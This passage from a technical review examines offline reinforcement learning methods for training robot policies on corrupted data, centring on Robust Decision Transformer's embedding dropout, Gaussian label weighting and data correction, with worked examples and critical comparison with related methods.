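Each positive result also has an error term for limited data, which shrinks as the dataset grows. As with the bound for IQL, the corruption terms don't shrink if the corruption rate stays the same.

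Tran and colleagues' bounds replace the total number of features with the number that matter, which is a large improvement when most are irrelevant. However, the fast estimator's error bound scales with $\epsilon^{1/4}$ instead of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is the corruption rate. If 1% of trajectories are corrupted, these values are 0.32 and 0.1, so the guarantee is about three times looser. Only the regression inside the algorithm is fast. Under the weaker coverage condition, the full algorithm still has to solve an optimisation problem for which Tran and colleagues know of no efficient method.

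Some of these methods also need to know how much corruption there is, which someone with a faulty log rarely knows. Ye and colleagues assume the learner knows $\zeta$. Zhang and colleagues proved that without full coverage, no method can adapt to an unknown $\epsilon$.

None of the bounds is very informative about the D4RL experiments. Errors in a random 30% of entries affect practically every 1,000-step trajectory, so by Tran and colleagues' measure, practically 100% of trajectories are corrupted. But the errors in the benchmark are random and limited in size, which makes them far milder than those the theory allows.

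A guarantee also doesn't ensure good results in practice. UWMSG, the practical method from Ye and colleagues' analysis, had the lowest average in Xu and colleagues' main experiment.

None of these theorems covers a return-conditioned model trained on corrupted data, so the evidence for DT's tolerance is experimental. The results for corrupted data concern value iteration and actor-critic methods, which learn values and use them to improve a policy. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' results do cover return conditioning, but they assume correct records. A theorem for DT would have to bound how much errors in states, actions and returns-to-go change the relationship the model learns between returns and actions.

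## Embedding dropout and errors in the model's inputs

A DT trained on corrupted data has to learn from windows that contain wrong entries. Robust Decision Transformer (RDT), Xu and colleagues' strengthened version of DT, includes embedding dropout to address this problem. During training, embedding dropout randomly sets some of the numbers that represent each input to zero, so that the model can't depend heavily on any one of them.

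### How embedding dropout works

RDT starts from the same embeddings as a plain DT, each the sum of a learned layer's output and a vector for the timestep. It then multiplies every embedding $h$, entry by entry, by a random mask:

$$\tilde{h} = \mathcal{M}(p) \otimes h.$$

Each entry of the mask is 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise. Returns, states and actions all use the same $p$.

Suppose the layer for states outputs (0.5, −1.0, 0.8, 0.2) and the time vector is (0.1, 0.2, −0.3, 0.0). Their sum is (0.6, −0.8, 0.5, 0.2). The mask (1, 0, 1, 1) turns it into (0.6, 0, 0.5, 0.2). The next time this state appears in training, the mask might be (1, 1, 1, 0), which gives (0.6, −0.8, 0.5, 0). The model has to predict the same action both times. Standard dropout code also divides the surviving entries by $1-p$, which keeps each entry's average over masks unchanged. It turns the mask off once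 training ends.

A smaller example shows why the model learns to rely on many features. Suppose two entries always equal 1 and the correct output is also 1. A model could give the first entry a weight of 1 and ignore the second, or give each a weight of 0.5. Without dropout, both models have zero error. With $p = 0.1$ and the standard scaling, the average squared error is 0.11 for the first model and 0.056 for the second, because losing one entry changes the output less when the other still contributes. Training with dropout therefore favours the second model. If an error then shifts the first entry by 0.4, the first model's output is off by 0.4 and the second's by 0.2.

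The benefit depends on the errors in the embedding's entries being at least partly independent. Random corruption alters each dimension of a state separately, but the learned layer mixes the dimensions, so one wrong reading can shift many entries of the embedding together. Spreading the weights across entries doesn't help against an error that all of them share.

Xu and colleagues describe the aim more broadly, as preventing the model from overfitting to particular harmful features. In a small dataset, a flexible network can use a chance error in one reading to memorise the action recorded with it. Dropout makes this harder by repeatedly removing the feature, but it doesn't identify or repair wrong entries.

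### Dropping raw readings or whole states

Dropout could instead mask the raw numbers, before the learned layers. Xu and colleagues object that this loses too much information from short inputs such as actions. In Kitchen, a state has 60 dimensions and an action has nine. A return-to-go has only one, so masking it would delete it completely. The learned layer turns that number into many, each a scaled copy of it plus an offset, so masking a tenth of them loses little information.

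DeFog, one of the baselines in the corruption experiments, hides whole states and returns. *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for remote control over an unreliable connection. When a frame (the state and return for one step) fails to arrive, the controller has to act on the last one it received.

DeFog's training imitates this. The program marks random frames in the dataset as dropped and overwrites each with the most recent frame it kept. If it drops the second and third of four states, the model receives $s_1, s_1, s_1, s_4$. It doesn't change the actions, because a controller has access to its own past actions. The program periodically draws a new set of frames to drop, so that frames dropped earlier are used again.

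The model also receives the number of steps since the last real frame (0, 1, 2 and 0 in this example) as a learned vector added to the state and return embeddings. After the main training, a shorter stage freezes most of the network and trains only the part that encodes this number and the part that outputs actions, usually with more frames missing than before.

This works well for lost frames. On expert walker2d recordings, Hu and colleagues found that DeFog's return barely fell when 80% of frames were missing at test time, while a plain DT's return came close to zero when more than 67% were missing.

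Corruption is a different problem because nothing tells the model which states are wrong. DeFog's gap lengths count only the frames that its own training procedure hid. Copying frames forward can also spread an error, since a wrong state that isn't hidden also fills the gap after it. The share of wrong states stays at 30% on average, but with 80% of frames hidden, a 20-step window contains only four or five separate readings instead of 20, so the model has much less history to make up for a wrong reading.

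Xu and colleagues give a similar reason for preferring embedding dropout. A corrupted trajectory has less redundant information than a clean one, so hiding whole entries does more harm. They trained four models on walker2d medium-replay data with corrupted states: a plain DT, a DT with 10% dropout on the raw state, a DT with 10% dropout on the state embedding, and DeFog. Embedding dropout gave the highest return.

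The result supports their choice but doesn't test the reason for it. That would require training the same four models on clean data and checking whether hiding whole states did less harm there. The comparison with DeFog also changes several things at once, including the gap lengths, the extra training stage and probably the amount hidden. Hu and colleagues hid 80% of frames when they trained on walker2d's medium-replay data, so with their settings the experiment would compare losing 80% of states with losing 10% of features. Since the raw dropout applied only to states, the experiment can't confirm the objection about short actions.

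The main experiment compares DeFog with a plain DT on all nine small datasets. Each cell gives DeFog's score first and DT's second.

| Datasets | Wrong states | Wrong actions | Wrong rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo, 10% of the data | 12.9 / 20.1 | 19.0 / 19.3 | 17.1 / 24.2 |
| Kitchen | 19.2 / 33.3 | 15.3 / 23.1 | 22.0 / 44.6 |
| Adroit, 1% of the data | 69.7 / 84.7 | 81.8 / 73.2 | 85.7 / 83.8 |
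| Average | 33.9 / 46.0 | 38.7 / 38.5 | 41.6 / 50.9 |

DeFog trailed DT by 12 points with wrong states, which fits the argument about redundancy. However, its worst results relative to DT came in Kitchen with wrong rewards, where every recorded state was correct. On kitchen-partial with wrong rewards, DeFog scored 7.9 and DT scored 47.1. Hiding states therefore seems to hurt performance in Kitchen whether or not the states contain errors, perhaps because the model needs the history to identify the next subtask.

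On Adroit data with wrong actions, DeFog beat DT by almost nine points. Hiding inputs may make it harder for the model to memorise wrong labels, and embedding dropout could have the same benefit.

### How much to drop

Xu and colleagues varied RDT's dropout rate on walker2d, kitchen-complete and relocate. A moderate rate, such as 0.1, made RDT more resistant to corruption, but rates of 0.5 or more could lower performance.

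The two-entry example suggests why high dropout rates can do harm. With the standard scaling, dropout adds error proportional to $p/(1-p)$, which is 0.11 at a rate of 0.1, 0.43 at 0.3 and 1 at 0.5. Raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.5 therefore multiplies the added error by nine. At 0.5, dropout also removes half of the current state, usually the model's most useful input, at every training step.

In all three tests, the actions had random errors but the states and returns were correct, so past actions were the only wrong inputs. The best dropout rate could be different for wrong states, the case that most obviously calls for dropout.

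The first version of the paper lists the embedding dropout rates that Xu and colleagues chose for each group of tasks. For the small datasets they mostly used 0.1, with 0.2 for the reduced MuJoCo data when rewards were corrupted. They used no embedding dropout on the full MuJoCo data, whichever element was corrupted, or on Kitchen with corrupted rewards. This makes sense if dropout mainly prevents overfitting, which is less of a danger with ten times as much data. It also means that RDT does not require embedding dropout in every setting.

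Results with only the states corrupted give a rough idea of how much dropout could contribute, because the action labels are all correct and defences against bad labels have less to correct. RDT averaged 53.6 in this setting and DT 46.0. This 7.6-point gain is smaller than RDT's gains with corrupted actions (17.8) or rewards (12.6), and it may not all come from dropout, because RDT also learns to predict rewards. Ablations that add or remove one defence at a time measure dropout's contribution more directly. Liu and colleagues judged that existing methods had made progress with corrupted actions and rewards but remained insufficient for states with many dimensions.

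### Noise after deployment

A deployed robot may have the same faulty sensors that corrupted its training data. To imitate this, Xu and colleagues trained policies on data with random errors in states, actions and rewards, and then also added noise to the states that each policy received at test time. They did this in two ways:

- Random noise shifts every dimension of the state by an amount drawn from between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.
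- Worst-of-50 noise draws 50 such shifted states and uses the one that most changes the action of a reference policy, an IQL agent trained on clean data.

They used scales $\epsilon$ of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and compared RDT with DT, RIQL and RORL.

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *RORL*, had designed RORL for test-time noise. It is a TD method that trains several $Q$ networks and tries to make values and actions change little around each recorded state. For every recorded pair $(s, a)$, it searches nearby for the state $\hat{s}$ that gives the largest smoothing loss. With $\delta = Q(\hat{s}, a) - Q(s, a)$, the loss is

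$$(1-\tau)\,\delta_+^2 + \tau\,\delta_-^2, \qquad \tau \le 0.5.$$

Here $\delta_+$ is the amount by which the nearby state's value is too high, and $\delta_-$ the amount by which it is too low. If $\tau$ is 0.2, a value that is 10 too high incurs a penalty of 80, and one that is 10 too low incurs a penalty of 20. Overestimates are penalised more because they can draw an offline policy towards actions the data don't support. RORL also lowers the values of nearby states where its networks disagree, and penalises the policy if a small shift in the state changes its actions a lot.

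On Kitchen and Adroit, RDT stayed stable even at a noise scale of 0.5, while DT and RIQL lost a lot of performance as the noise grew. RORL failed on these tasks, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the corrupted training data. This is plausible because RORL's smoothing doesn't correct the rewards and next states in its TD targets. But CQL, another TD method, scored about zero on Adroit even after Liu and colleagues had repaired the data. RORL might also have failed there without any corruption, so its result is weak evidence about smoothing as a defence.

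The noise was milder than a scale of 0.5 may suggest. Yang, Bai and colleagues apply their noise to normalized states, where each dimension has a standard deviation of 1. If the scale means the same here, random noise at 0.5 has a variance of 0.083 in each dimension. The corruption in the training states has an average variance of 0.1, so the policies had already trained on inputs about as noisy. The training errors were larger, however, and affected fewer steps.

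Worst-of-50 noise is also a fairly weak attack. It targets the reference policy rather than the tested policy, and 50 random draws cover very little of a 60-dimensional state space. The *RORL* paper includes a stronger attack that uses the tested policy's gradients to find the most harmful shift. This attack considerably reduced CQL's performance on walker2d at scales no larger than 0.15. RDT's stability doesn't show that it would withstand a gradient-based attack of this kind.

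The experiment also doesn't show that dropout is responsible, because the comparison didn't include a DT with dropout alone or an RDT without it. Dropout is the obvious candidate, since it is the only one of RDT's defences that disturbs the inputs during training. But RDT also predicts rewards, gives less weight to suspect labels and corrects the dataset, and any of these could produce a better policy that copes better with noise.

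One result suggests that RDT's advantage under noise may not always depend on dropout. Xu and colleagues repeated the noise tests on policies trained with only one corrupted element, and RDT again did best on both Kitchen and Adroit. These tests included Kitchen with corrupted rewards, for which the first version of the paper lists a dropout rate of zero. If the noise test used the same settings, RDT's advantage in that case came entirely from its other components.

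The published noise tests do not include MuJoCo tasks, and Xu and colleagues leave improving robustness on those tasks to future work. These tasks could well be harder, because a single badly timed action can make the hopper or walker2d robot fall, which ends the episode.

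## Weighting training labels by how well they fit

Embedding dropout acts on a model's inputs, so a wrong action can still serve as a training label. RDT handles wrong labels with Gaussian weighted learning, which compares each label with the model's own prediction and gives the label less weight when the two are far apart. This works only if wrong labels are harder to predict than correct ones.

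### Why wrong labels tend to stand out

Suppose a robot took nearly the same action in 100 similar states, and the log has random errors in 30 of those actions. The 70 correct labels all pull the model's prediction towards the same value, while the 30 wrong ones pull in different directions and mostly cancel out. The prediction soon moves close to the correct action, so it differs only slightly from the correct labels and more from the wrong ones.

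Xu and colleagues took the idea from supervised learning. Research has found that classifiers trained with wrong labels usually learn the patterns many examples share before they memorise individual mistakes. When Xu and colleagues corrupted some actions, the loss was larger on the wrong labels than on the correct ones. Adding the weights reduced overfitting to the wrong labels and slightly lowered the loss on the correct ones.

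Prediction errors become better at separating corrupted labels from clean ones as training proceeds. RDT also flags labels with unusually large errors so that it can replace them. Early in training, few of the flagged actions are corrupted, but by epoch 50 of 100, 80 to 90% are. RDT waits until then to replace labels, whereas it applies the weights from the first update, when prediction errors are least informative.

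The difference can also disappear later in training. RDT's default training run makes 100,000 updates, each on 64 windows of 20 steps. With 20,000 transitions, each recorded action serves as a label about 6,400 times. A large enough network can memorise a wrong label in that many passes, after which the error is close to zero and the label regains its full weight. The weights slow this down by reducing the label's influence before the network has fitted it.

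### What the weight does to the loss

Let $\delta$ be the distance between the predicted and the recorded action. The label's weight is

$$w = e^{-\beta\delta^2},$$

and its contribution to the loss is $w\delta^2$. The setting $\beta$ controls how strict the weighting is, and $\beta = 0$ turns it off. With $\beta = 1$, errors of 0.1, 1 and 2 get weights of 0.99, 0.37 and 0.02. With $\beta = 30$, an error of only 0.3 gets a weight of 0.07.

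Training treats $w$ as a fixed number, so no gradient flows through it. The gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$ is then

$$2\delta\, e^{-\beta\delta^2},$$

which is also the gradient of

$$\frac{1 - e^{-\beta\delta^2}}{\beta}.$$

This function is called the Welsch loss, or correntropy loss. It is close to $\delta^2$ for small errors and levels off at $1/\beta$ for large ones, so no single label can add more than $1/\beta$ to the loss. The gradient, which measures how strongly a label influences the prediction, peaks at $\delta = 1/\sqrt{2\beta}$ (0.71 for $\beta = 1$) and then falls towards zero as the error grows.

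Blocking the gradient through $w$ is essential. Otherwise, the total gradient would be $2\delta(1 - \beta\delta^2)e^{-\beta\delta^2}$, which turns negative once $\delta$ exceeds $1/\sqrt{\beta}$. Training would then push the prediction away from badly fitted labels, because a larger error shrinks the weight faster than it raises the squared error.

The Huber loss, which RIQL uses, is a milder alternative. It is quadratic up to a threshold and linear beyond it, so a label's pull stops growing once its error passes the threshold but does not shrink. The table compares the pull of one label under three losses, with $\beta = 1$ and a Huber threshold of 1, scaled so that all three agree for very small errors.

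| Error | Gaussian weight | Pull, squared loss | Pull, Huber loss | Pull, Gaussian weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 0.001 |

Suppose ten labels describe the same one-dimensional action, seven at the correct value of 0 and three at 2. Squared loss gives their mean, 0.6. Huber loss gives 0.43, and the Gaussian weights give 0.02, almost removing the effect of the wrong labels. But the Gaussian result depends on where training starts. If the prediction starts above about 1.46, it settles at 1.86, close to the wrong labels, because the correct labels are far enough away to get little weight. Squared loss and Huber loss each give the same result from any starting point.

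The start of training is therefore delicate when $\beta$ is large. The formula adds up the squared errors over all dimensions of an action. In Kitchen, where actions have nine dimensions, an error of 0.1 in each gives $\delta = 0.3$ and the weight of 0.07 above. An error of 0.3 in each gives a weight of almost zero. An untrained network could easily be that far off on most labels, so the few it fits would dominate the first updates. Training need not stall, because the AdamW optimiser that Xu and colleagues use enlarges its steps when gradients are small, but it may start in a poor direction.

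### When a large error doesn't mean a wrong label

A correct action can be hard to predict because it is rare. Suppose a walking robot nearly falls once in the dataset and recovers with an action at a distance of 1 from the model's prediction. That label keeps 37% of its weight with $\beta = 1$ and almost none with $\beta = 10$. Ordinary training would probably learn the recovery eventually, if the network can distinguish the near-fall from normal walking. The Gaussian weight depends only on the distance, so the recovery gets the same weight as a recording error of the same size. This could hurt performance on robots that can fall, such as hopper and walker2d.

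Some states have several good actions. For example, a person can steer a robot arm around an obstacle on either side. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* that real robot recordings often contain distinct actions for similar situations. If half the labels are −1 (left) and half are 1 (right), squared loss predicts 0, which steers into the obstacle. With Gaussian weights and $\beta$ above 0.5, a prediction of 0 is unstable. A small move to one side gives the nearer labels more weight and the others less, so the prediction settles close to one of the two actions. The arm then avoids the obstacle because training ignores half the labels, even though they are correct.

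Errors that repeat are a more serious problem. Suppose a logging fault reverses the recorded action whenever the robot's hand is in a certain position. The wrong labels are consistent, so the model learns them early and gives them full weight, and any correct labels from that position look like outliers. Adversarial corruption may also produce repeated errors, because an attack that searches for low-value actions will probably find similar ones in similar states.

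A corrupted state can also make an accurately recorded action hard to predict, which lowers the label's weight. This may still be useful, since the pair would teach a false link between state and action, but it throws away some information in an already small dataset.

### The chosen settings and the gain for behaviour cloning

The values of $\beta$ that Xu and colleagues chose for actions vary by a factor of 300 across the small datasets.

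| Datasets | Corrupted element | $\beta$ for actions | Error at which the weight is one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo, 10% of the data | any | 1 | 0.83 |
| Kitchen | any | 30 | 0.15 |
| Adroit, 1% of the data | actions | 10 | 0.26 |
| Adroit, 1% of the data | states or rewards | 0.1 | 2.6 |

They picked one setting for each group of tasks instead of tuning it for every dataset, which makes overfitting to the benchmark less likely. However, the Adroit setting is 100 times larger when actions are corrupted than when states or rewards are, and someone with a faulty log may not know which of the three is wrong.

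RDT weights the labels for its reward predictions in the same way. Training a model to predict rewards turns wrong rewards into wrong labels, and a DT that predicted rewards without any of RDT's defences performed poorly when rewards were corrupted. Randomly replaced rewards usually get little weight, though. With $\beta = 1$, the MuJoCo setting, a reward label keeps more than a tenth of its weight only if it is within about 1.5 of the prediction. A random draw between −30 and 30 is that close about 5% of the time.

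Random action errors stand out much less. Suppose each of walker2d's six action dimensions has a standard deviation of 0.5. Random corruption then adds about 0.5 to $\delta^2$ on average, and a label with that much error keeps about 61% of its weight at $\beta = 1$. A larger $\beta$ would reduce that weight further, but it would also reduce the weight of correct actions, which are hard to predict too because the robot was still exploring when it produced the medium-replay data.

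This may be why walker2d did best with a small $\beta$, such as 0.1, when Xu and colleagues varied the setting under random action corruption. Kitchen-complete and relocate did better with larger values. Xu and colleagues took this to mean that the weighting affects those two tasks less. The opposite reading seems more natural. A small $\beta$ nearly turns the weighting off, so the task that does best with it probably gains least from the weighting.

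The clearest test of the weights is on behaviour cloning (BC), to which Xu and colleagues added them without RDT's other defences. The average score over the 27 combinations of dataset and random corruption rose from 31.1 to 33.7. As before, BC's scores under reward corruption serve as its clean scores. Each cell gives plain BC's score first, then weighted BC's.

| Datasets | Clean | Random state errors | Random action errors | Adversarial action errors |
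|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo, 10% of the data | 10.6 / 10.2 | 8.6 / 8.3 | 8.1 / 8.2 | 4.2 / 4.3 |
| Kitchen | 36.3 / 41.5 | 16.8 / 23.5 | 22.8 / 26.0 | 6.2 / 11.5 |
| Adroit, 1% of the data | 69.7 / 68.7 | 57.8 / 58.7 | 49.1 / 57.8 | 8.4 / 20.7 |
| Average | 38.9 / 40.1 | 27.2 / 30.2 | 26.6 / 30.7 | 6.3 / 12.2 |

In Kitchen, the weights raised the score by about 5 points when every label was correct and by similar amounts when some were wrong, so most of the gain evidently didn't come from defending against corruption. It may have come from helping the model commit to one action where human demonstrators had chosen different ones in similar situations. Adroit gives better evidence of a defence, because the weights helped when actions were wrong but not when they were right. In MuJoCo, the weights made almost no difference.

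Random action errors lowered plain BC's score by 12.3 points on average, and weighting the labels recovered a third of that loss. Adversarial errors lowered it by 32.6 points, and weighting recovered less than a fifth. The smaller recovery is consistent with the concern that weighting helps less when errors agree with one another, although the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

### Huber loss and quantile values in RIQL

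RIQL applies a similar idea to value targets. Yang and colleagues built it from IQL by rescaling every dimension of the state to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, replacing the squared loss for $Q$ with the Huber loss, and training three or five $Q$ networks instead of two.

With $x$ as the difference between the target $r + \gamma V(s')$ and the estimate $Q(s,a)$, their Huber loss is

$$\ell(x) = \begin{cases} x^2/(2\kappa) & \text{if } |x| \le \kappa, \\ |x| - \kappa/2 & \text{if } |x| > \kappa. \end{cases}$$

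RIQL uses thresholds $\kappa$ between 0.1 and 3, so a target that is off by 1,000 influences the estimate no more than one that is off by 3. This is how RIQL handles heavy-tailed targets. With such low thresholds, the estimate is often closer to the median of the targets than to their mean.

IQL takes the lower of two estimates. RIQL uses more networks, sorts their estimates and takes a low quantile, interpolating where necessary. If five networks estimate 80, 90, 100, 105 and 110, the minimum is 80, the 0.1 quantile is 84 and the 0.25 quantile is 90. The quantile falls further below the mean when the networks disagree more. Yang and colleagues found that this penalty was larger for corrupted data than for clean data.

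A lower $Q$ also makes the policy imitate the recorded action less, since IQL and RIQL weight each action by $e^{\beta(Q - V)}$. (This $\beta$ is not the one in RDT.) RIQL's imitation weights depend on whether an action seems valuable and the networks agree about it, but not on whether the policy can predict it, so a rare action can keep a high weight if it led to good results and the networks agree.

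On the full medium-replay datasets, RIQL averaged 60.0 under random corruption, compared with 43.6 for IQL. Under adversarial corruption, RIQL averaged 56.2 and IQL averaged 33.1. RIQL's gain over IQL under random corruption varies greatly depending on which element of the data is corrupted.

| Corrupted element | IQL | RIQL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 33.5 | 39.4 | 5.9 |
| Actions | 63.3 | 72.7 | 9.4 |
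| Rewards | 59.1 | 70.5 | 11.4 |
| Next states | 18.6 | 57.6 | 39.0 |

About 60% of RIQL's total gain comes from cases where next states are corrupted. When Yang and colleagues corrupted all four elements and removed RIQL's changes one at a time, removing the Huber loss reduced performance the most. RIQL therefore helps most against a kind of error that a DT never encounters separately.

### Weighting by uncertainty

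UWMSG gives less weight to TD errors where its value networks disagree more. Ye and colleagues built it on MSG, a method that trains a group of $Q$ networks, each on its own targets, and then trains the policy to maximise a value estimate that is lower where the networks disagree. UWMSG trains ten networks and divides each squared TD error by the standard deviation of their estimates, or by 1 if the standard deviation is below 1.

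This weight depends on the state and action but not on the label. If two transitions share a state and action and only one has a corrupted reward, UWMSG gives both the same weight, whereas a Gaussian weight would give more weight to the one whose label is closer to the prediction.

This design comes from the theory for linear models, where the uncertainty about a sample is roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$ and $n$ is the effective number of similar samples. A corrupted label among 100 similar ones barely moves the estimate, but one among four can move it a lot. Ye and colleagues therefore give less weight to samples with few neighbours, to limit the damage an error there could do. Rare correct actions lose influence under this method too, but as a deliberate precaution. Since the uncertainties in the formula depend on the weights, the theoretical algorithm starts with equal weights and recomputes them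 until none of the divisors grows by more than a factor of two.

Ye and colleagues tested UWMSG on three MuJoCo robots with random or adversarial corruption of rewards or next states. UWMSG beat MSG in all 12 combinations, with an average return of 2,212.8 against MSG's 1,083.6. The averages use raw returns, which are much larger for halfcheetah than for the other robots, so halfcheetah accounts for about two thirds of the difference.

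Later results support only part of this. *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports normalized scores under random corruption. UWMSG averaged 52.8 and MSG 20.3 when rewards were corrupted, but UWMSG averaged 3.1 and MSG 7.2 when next states were corrupted, so the weights gave no protection against corrupted next states.

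Yang, Wang and colleagues (a separate group from RIQL's, although both lead authors are called Rui Yang) propose a method called TRACER. It learns a distribution over possible returns for each state and action, using the recorded states, actions and rewards as evidence about that distribution. TRACER then weights part of its value loss by

$$\frac{1}{e^{H}},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the distribution, a measure of how spread out it is. For a uniform distribution, $e^H$ is simply its width. An estimate spread evenly over a range of 50 would get a fifth of the weight of one spread over a range of 10, before TRACER rescales the entropies within each batch. The method trains its policy in the same way as RIQL.

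To check that corrupted data has higher entropy, Yang, Wang and colleagues drew 500 batches, each with 32 clean and 32 corrupted transitions, and counted how often the corrupted half had the higher average entropy. The count fluctuated but rose during training. Corrupted data tended to have higher entropy even when training did not use the weights.

However, comparing averages is much easier than judging single transitions. Suppose entropy is normally distributed in both groups and averages half a standard deviation higher for corrupted data. The average over 32 corrupted transitions would exceed the average over 32 clean ones about 98% of the time, but a single corrupted transition would have higher entropy than a single clean one only 64% of the time. TRACER has to weight transitions one at a time, so the test is weak evidence of how often it weights them correctly.

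TRACER scores slightly higher than RIQL when only one element is corrupted, with 61.1 against 60.0 for random errors and 58.1 against 56.2 for adversarial ones. With all four elements corrupted, TRACER averaged 24.5 and RIQL averaged 20.3. Even this larger gap is uncertain, because the spread across seeds in that test was as large as 10 points on hopper.

### Changing the optimiser instead

*Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* objects that corrupted data may not always show up as uncertainty or inconsistency. It leaves every label in place and changes the optimiser. Its premise is that corrupted data leads training to "sharp" solutions, where a small change in the network's parameters raises the loss a lot.

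Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for flatter solutions. Each update first moves the parameters $\theta$ a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss $L$ fastest:

$$\theta' = \theta + \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\|\nabla L(\theta)\|}.$$

It then computes the gradient at $\theta'$ and uses it to update the original $\theta$, which takes two gradient computations instead of one. The paper applies the method only to the network for $V$, because applying it to the policy or the $Q$ networks alone lowered RIQL's score in a test on halfcheetah.

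The main tests corrupted either the states alone or the states, actions and rewards together.

| Corruption | IQL | IQL, sharpness-aware | RIQL | RIQL, sharpness-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 34.5 | 44.4 | 34.0 | 39.5 |
| Adversarial | 22.5 | 36.0 | 38.2 | 40.1 |

IQL scored higher with the new optimiser in all 12 settings, which fits the paper's description of the improvement as consistent, but two hopper settings account for almost four fifths of IQL's gain under adversarial corruption. RIQL scored lower in four of its 12 settings, falling from 60.4 to 49.8 on hopper when adversarial errors affected all three elements. Each result uses three seeds, so the averages are more credible than any single setting. Under random corruption, plain IQL with the new optimiser beat RIQL with or without it, so a general change to training can matter as much as a defence designed for corrupted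 data. The paper does not test the optimiser on a DT.

### Judging an action by what followed

Zhang, Luo and colleagues adapt a large pretrained robot policy to new recordings with a method they call posterior-transition reweighting, which weights each recorded action by its consequences. They train the policy through supervised learning, without rewards or value estimates.

For each short sequence of actions, the method encodes the camera image recorded afterwards and mixes it with images that followed other actions. A small additional network has to pick out the right one, given the situation and the actions. If it assigns probability $p$ to the correct image among $N$ candidates, the weight is

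$$(pN)^{1/\beta},$$

clipped to lie between 0.25 and 4. With 100 candidates, a guess at random has $p = 0.01$ and gives a weight of 1. At $\beta = 1.5$, the initial setting, $p = 0.05$ gives about 2.9, and $p = 0.001$ gives the minimum of 0.25. Training then divides by the sum of the weights, so only their relative sizes matter.

By the end of training, the logarithm of $pN$ averaged roughly 2.8 to 3.8. At $\beta = 1.5$, any example with a value above 2.1 gets the maximum weight of 4. Late in training, a typical example therefore seems to get the maximum weight, and the method mostly works by reducing the influence of examples with unclear consequences.

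This avoids some of the problems with prediction error. A rare recovery, or each of several good actions, can keep its weight if it visibly changes what happens next. The consequences can also reveal a recording error, such as the door handle logged as turning the wrong way. But holding still can be the right action, and an image taken afterwards may contain little information about it.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues tested the method on two collections of simulated manipulation tasks, LIBERO and RoboCasa. They added noise to the actions in 30% of trajectories, cut 25% short, and gave 20% the wrong written instruction, first separately and then together. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts with all three corruptions combined.

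| Tasks | Equal weights, clean | Equal weights, corrupted | Reweighted, clean | Reweighted, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 98.3 | 85.4 | 97.8 | 91.0 |
| RoboCasa | 54.2 | 36.4 | 55.6 | 45.8 |

Reweighting roughly halved the performance lost to corruption, from 12.9 to 6.8 points on LIBERO and from 17.8 to 9.8 on RoboCasa. With action noise alone on LIBERO, the loss fell from 5.1 points to 2.4. These gains are larger than those from Gaussian weights in BC, but the policies, tasks and errors all differ, and no experiment compares the two methods directly.

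Removing the limits on the weights lowered success on clean data by 2.3 points on LIBERO and 6.5 on RoboCasa. RDT's Gaussian weights never exceed 1, so they can't inflate a label's influence, but they have no lower limit. A minimum such as 0.25 would let rare correct actions keep some influence, but wrong labels would keep some too.

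## Correcting the dataset

Gaussian weights reduce a wrong label's influence on the model, but the wrong entry stays in the dataset and the model still receives it as an input. RDT's remaining defence, iterative data correction, overwrites suspect actions and rewards with the model's own predictions. ADG, a separate method, repairs the dataset before policy training begins and can also repair states.

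### How iterative data correction works

During training, RDT measures the distance $\delta$ between each prediction and the recorded label. It keeps a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of these distances, separately for actions and rewards, and gives each label a z-score:

$$z = \frac{\delta - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

If the z-score is above a threshold, RDT treats the label as corrupted and permanently replaces it with the prediction. Suppose errors average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the model predicts an action of 0.5 where the dataset has 1.3. The error is 0.8, so $z$ is 6. If that is above the threshold, RDT replaces 1.3 with 0.5 in the dataset, and later batches use 0.5 both as the label and as part of the history.

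After replacing a reward, RDT recalculates the returns-to-go. In the earlier three-step example, a middle reward recorded as −20 instead of 0 made the returns-to-go −17, −18 and 2. If the model predicts 0.5 for the middle reward, they become 3.5, 2.5 and 2, close to the true values of 3, 2 and 2.

A replaced label has almost no direct influence on training at first. It equals the model's prediction, so its error is zero and it doesn't change the model, much as if its Gaussian weight were zero. Correction therefore adds to weighting mostly by making the inputs cleaner.

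Xu and colleagues started the correction at epoch 50 of 100. They corrected actions only when the actions were corrupted and rewards only when the rewards were, so a user would need to know which element is corrupted. When only the states were corrupted, RDT corrected nothing.

### How many errors it finds

Xu and colleagues added correction to a plain DT and trained it on data with corrupted actions. By epoch 50, the precision, or share of flagged actions that were corrupted, was 80 to 90%. Flagging actions at random would give 30%, so the z-score carries information about which actions are corrupted.

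Precision doesn't show how many errors the test missed. If 6,000 of a dataset's 20,000 actions are wrong, a test that flags 100 actions, 85 of them correctly, has a precision of 85% but misses 5,915 errors. A test that flags 6,000 actions, 5,100 of them correctly, has the same precision and misses 900. Xu and colleagues don't report the share of errors found, which would distinguish these cases.

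They report that the average squared difference between corrected and original data fell to near zero on walker2d, kitchen-complete and relocate, which suggests that the replacements were accurate. But if that average covers only the replaced entries, it doesn't show how many errors were left uncorrected.

### The threshold

How many errors the test can find depends on the threshold, and the published rule is odd. Xu and colleagues print the condition as

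$$z > \zeta\sigma,$$

and Xu and colleagues repeat it in their conference slides. They set $\zeta$ to 5 for actions in Kitchen and 6 everywhere else. The usual outlier rule would be $z > \zeta$. Since $z$ has already been divided by $\sigma$, the extra $\sigma$ makes the cut-off depend on how large the errors happen to be.

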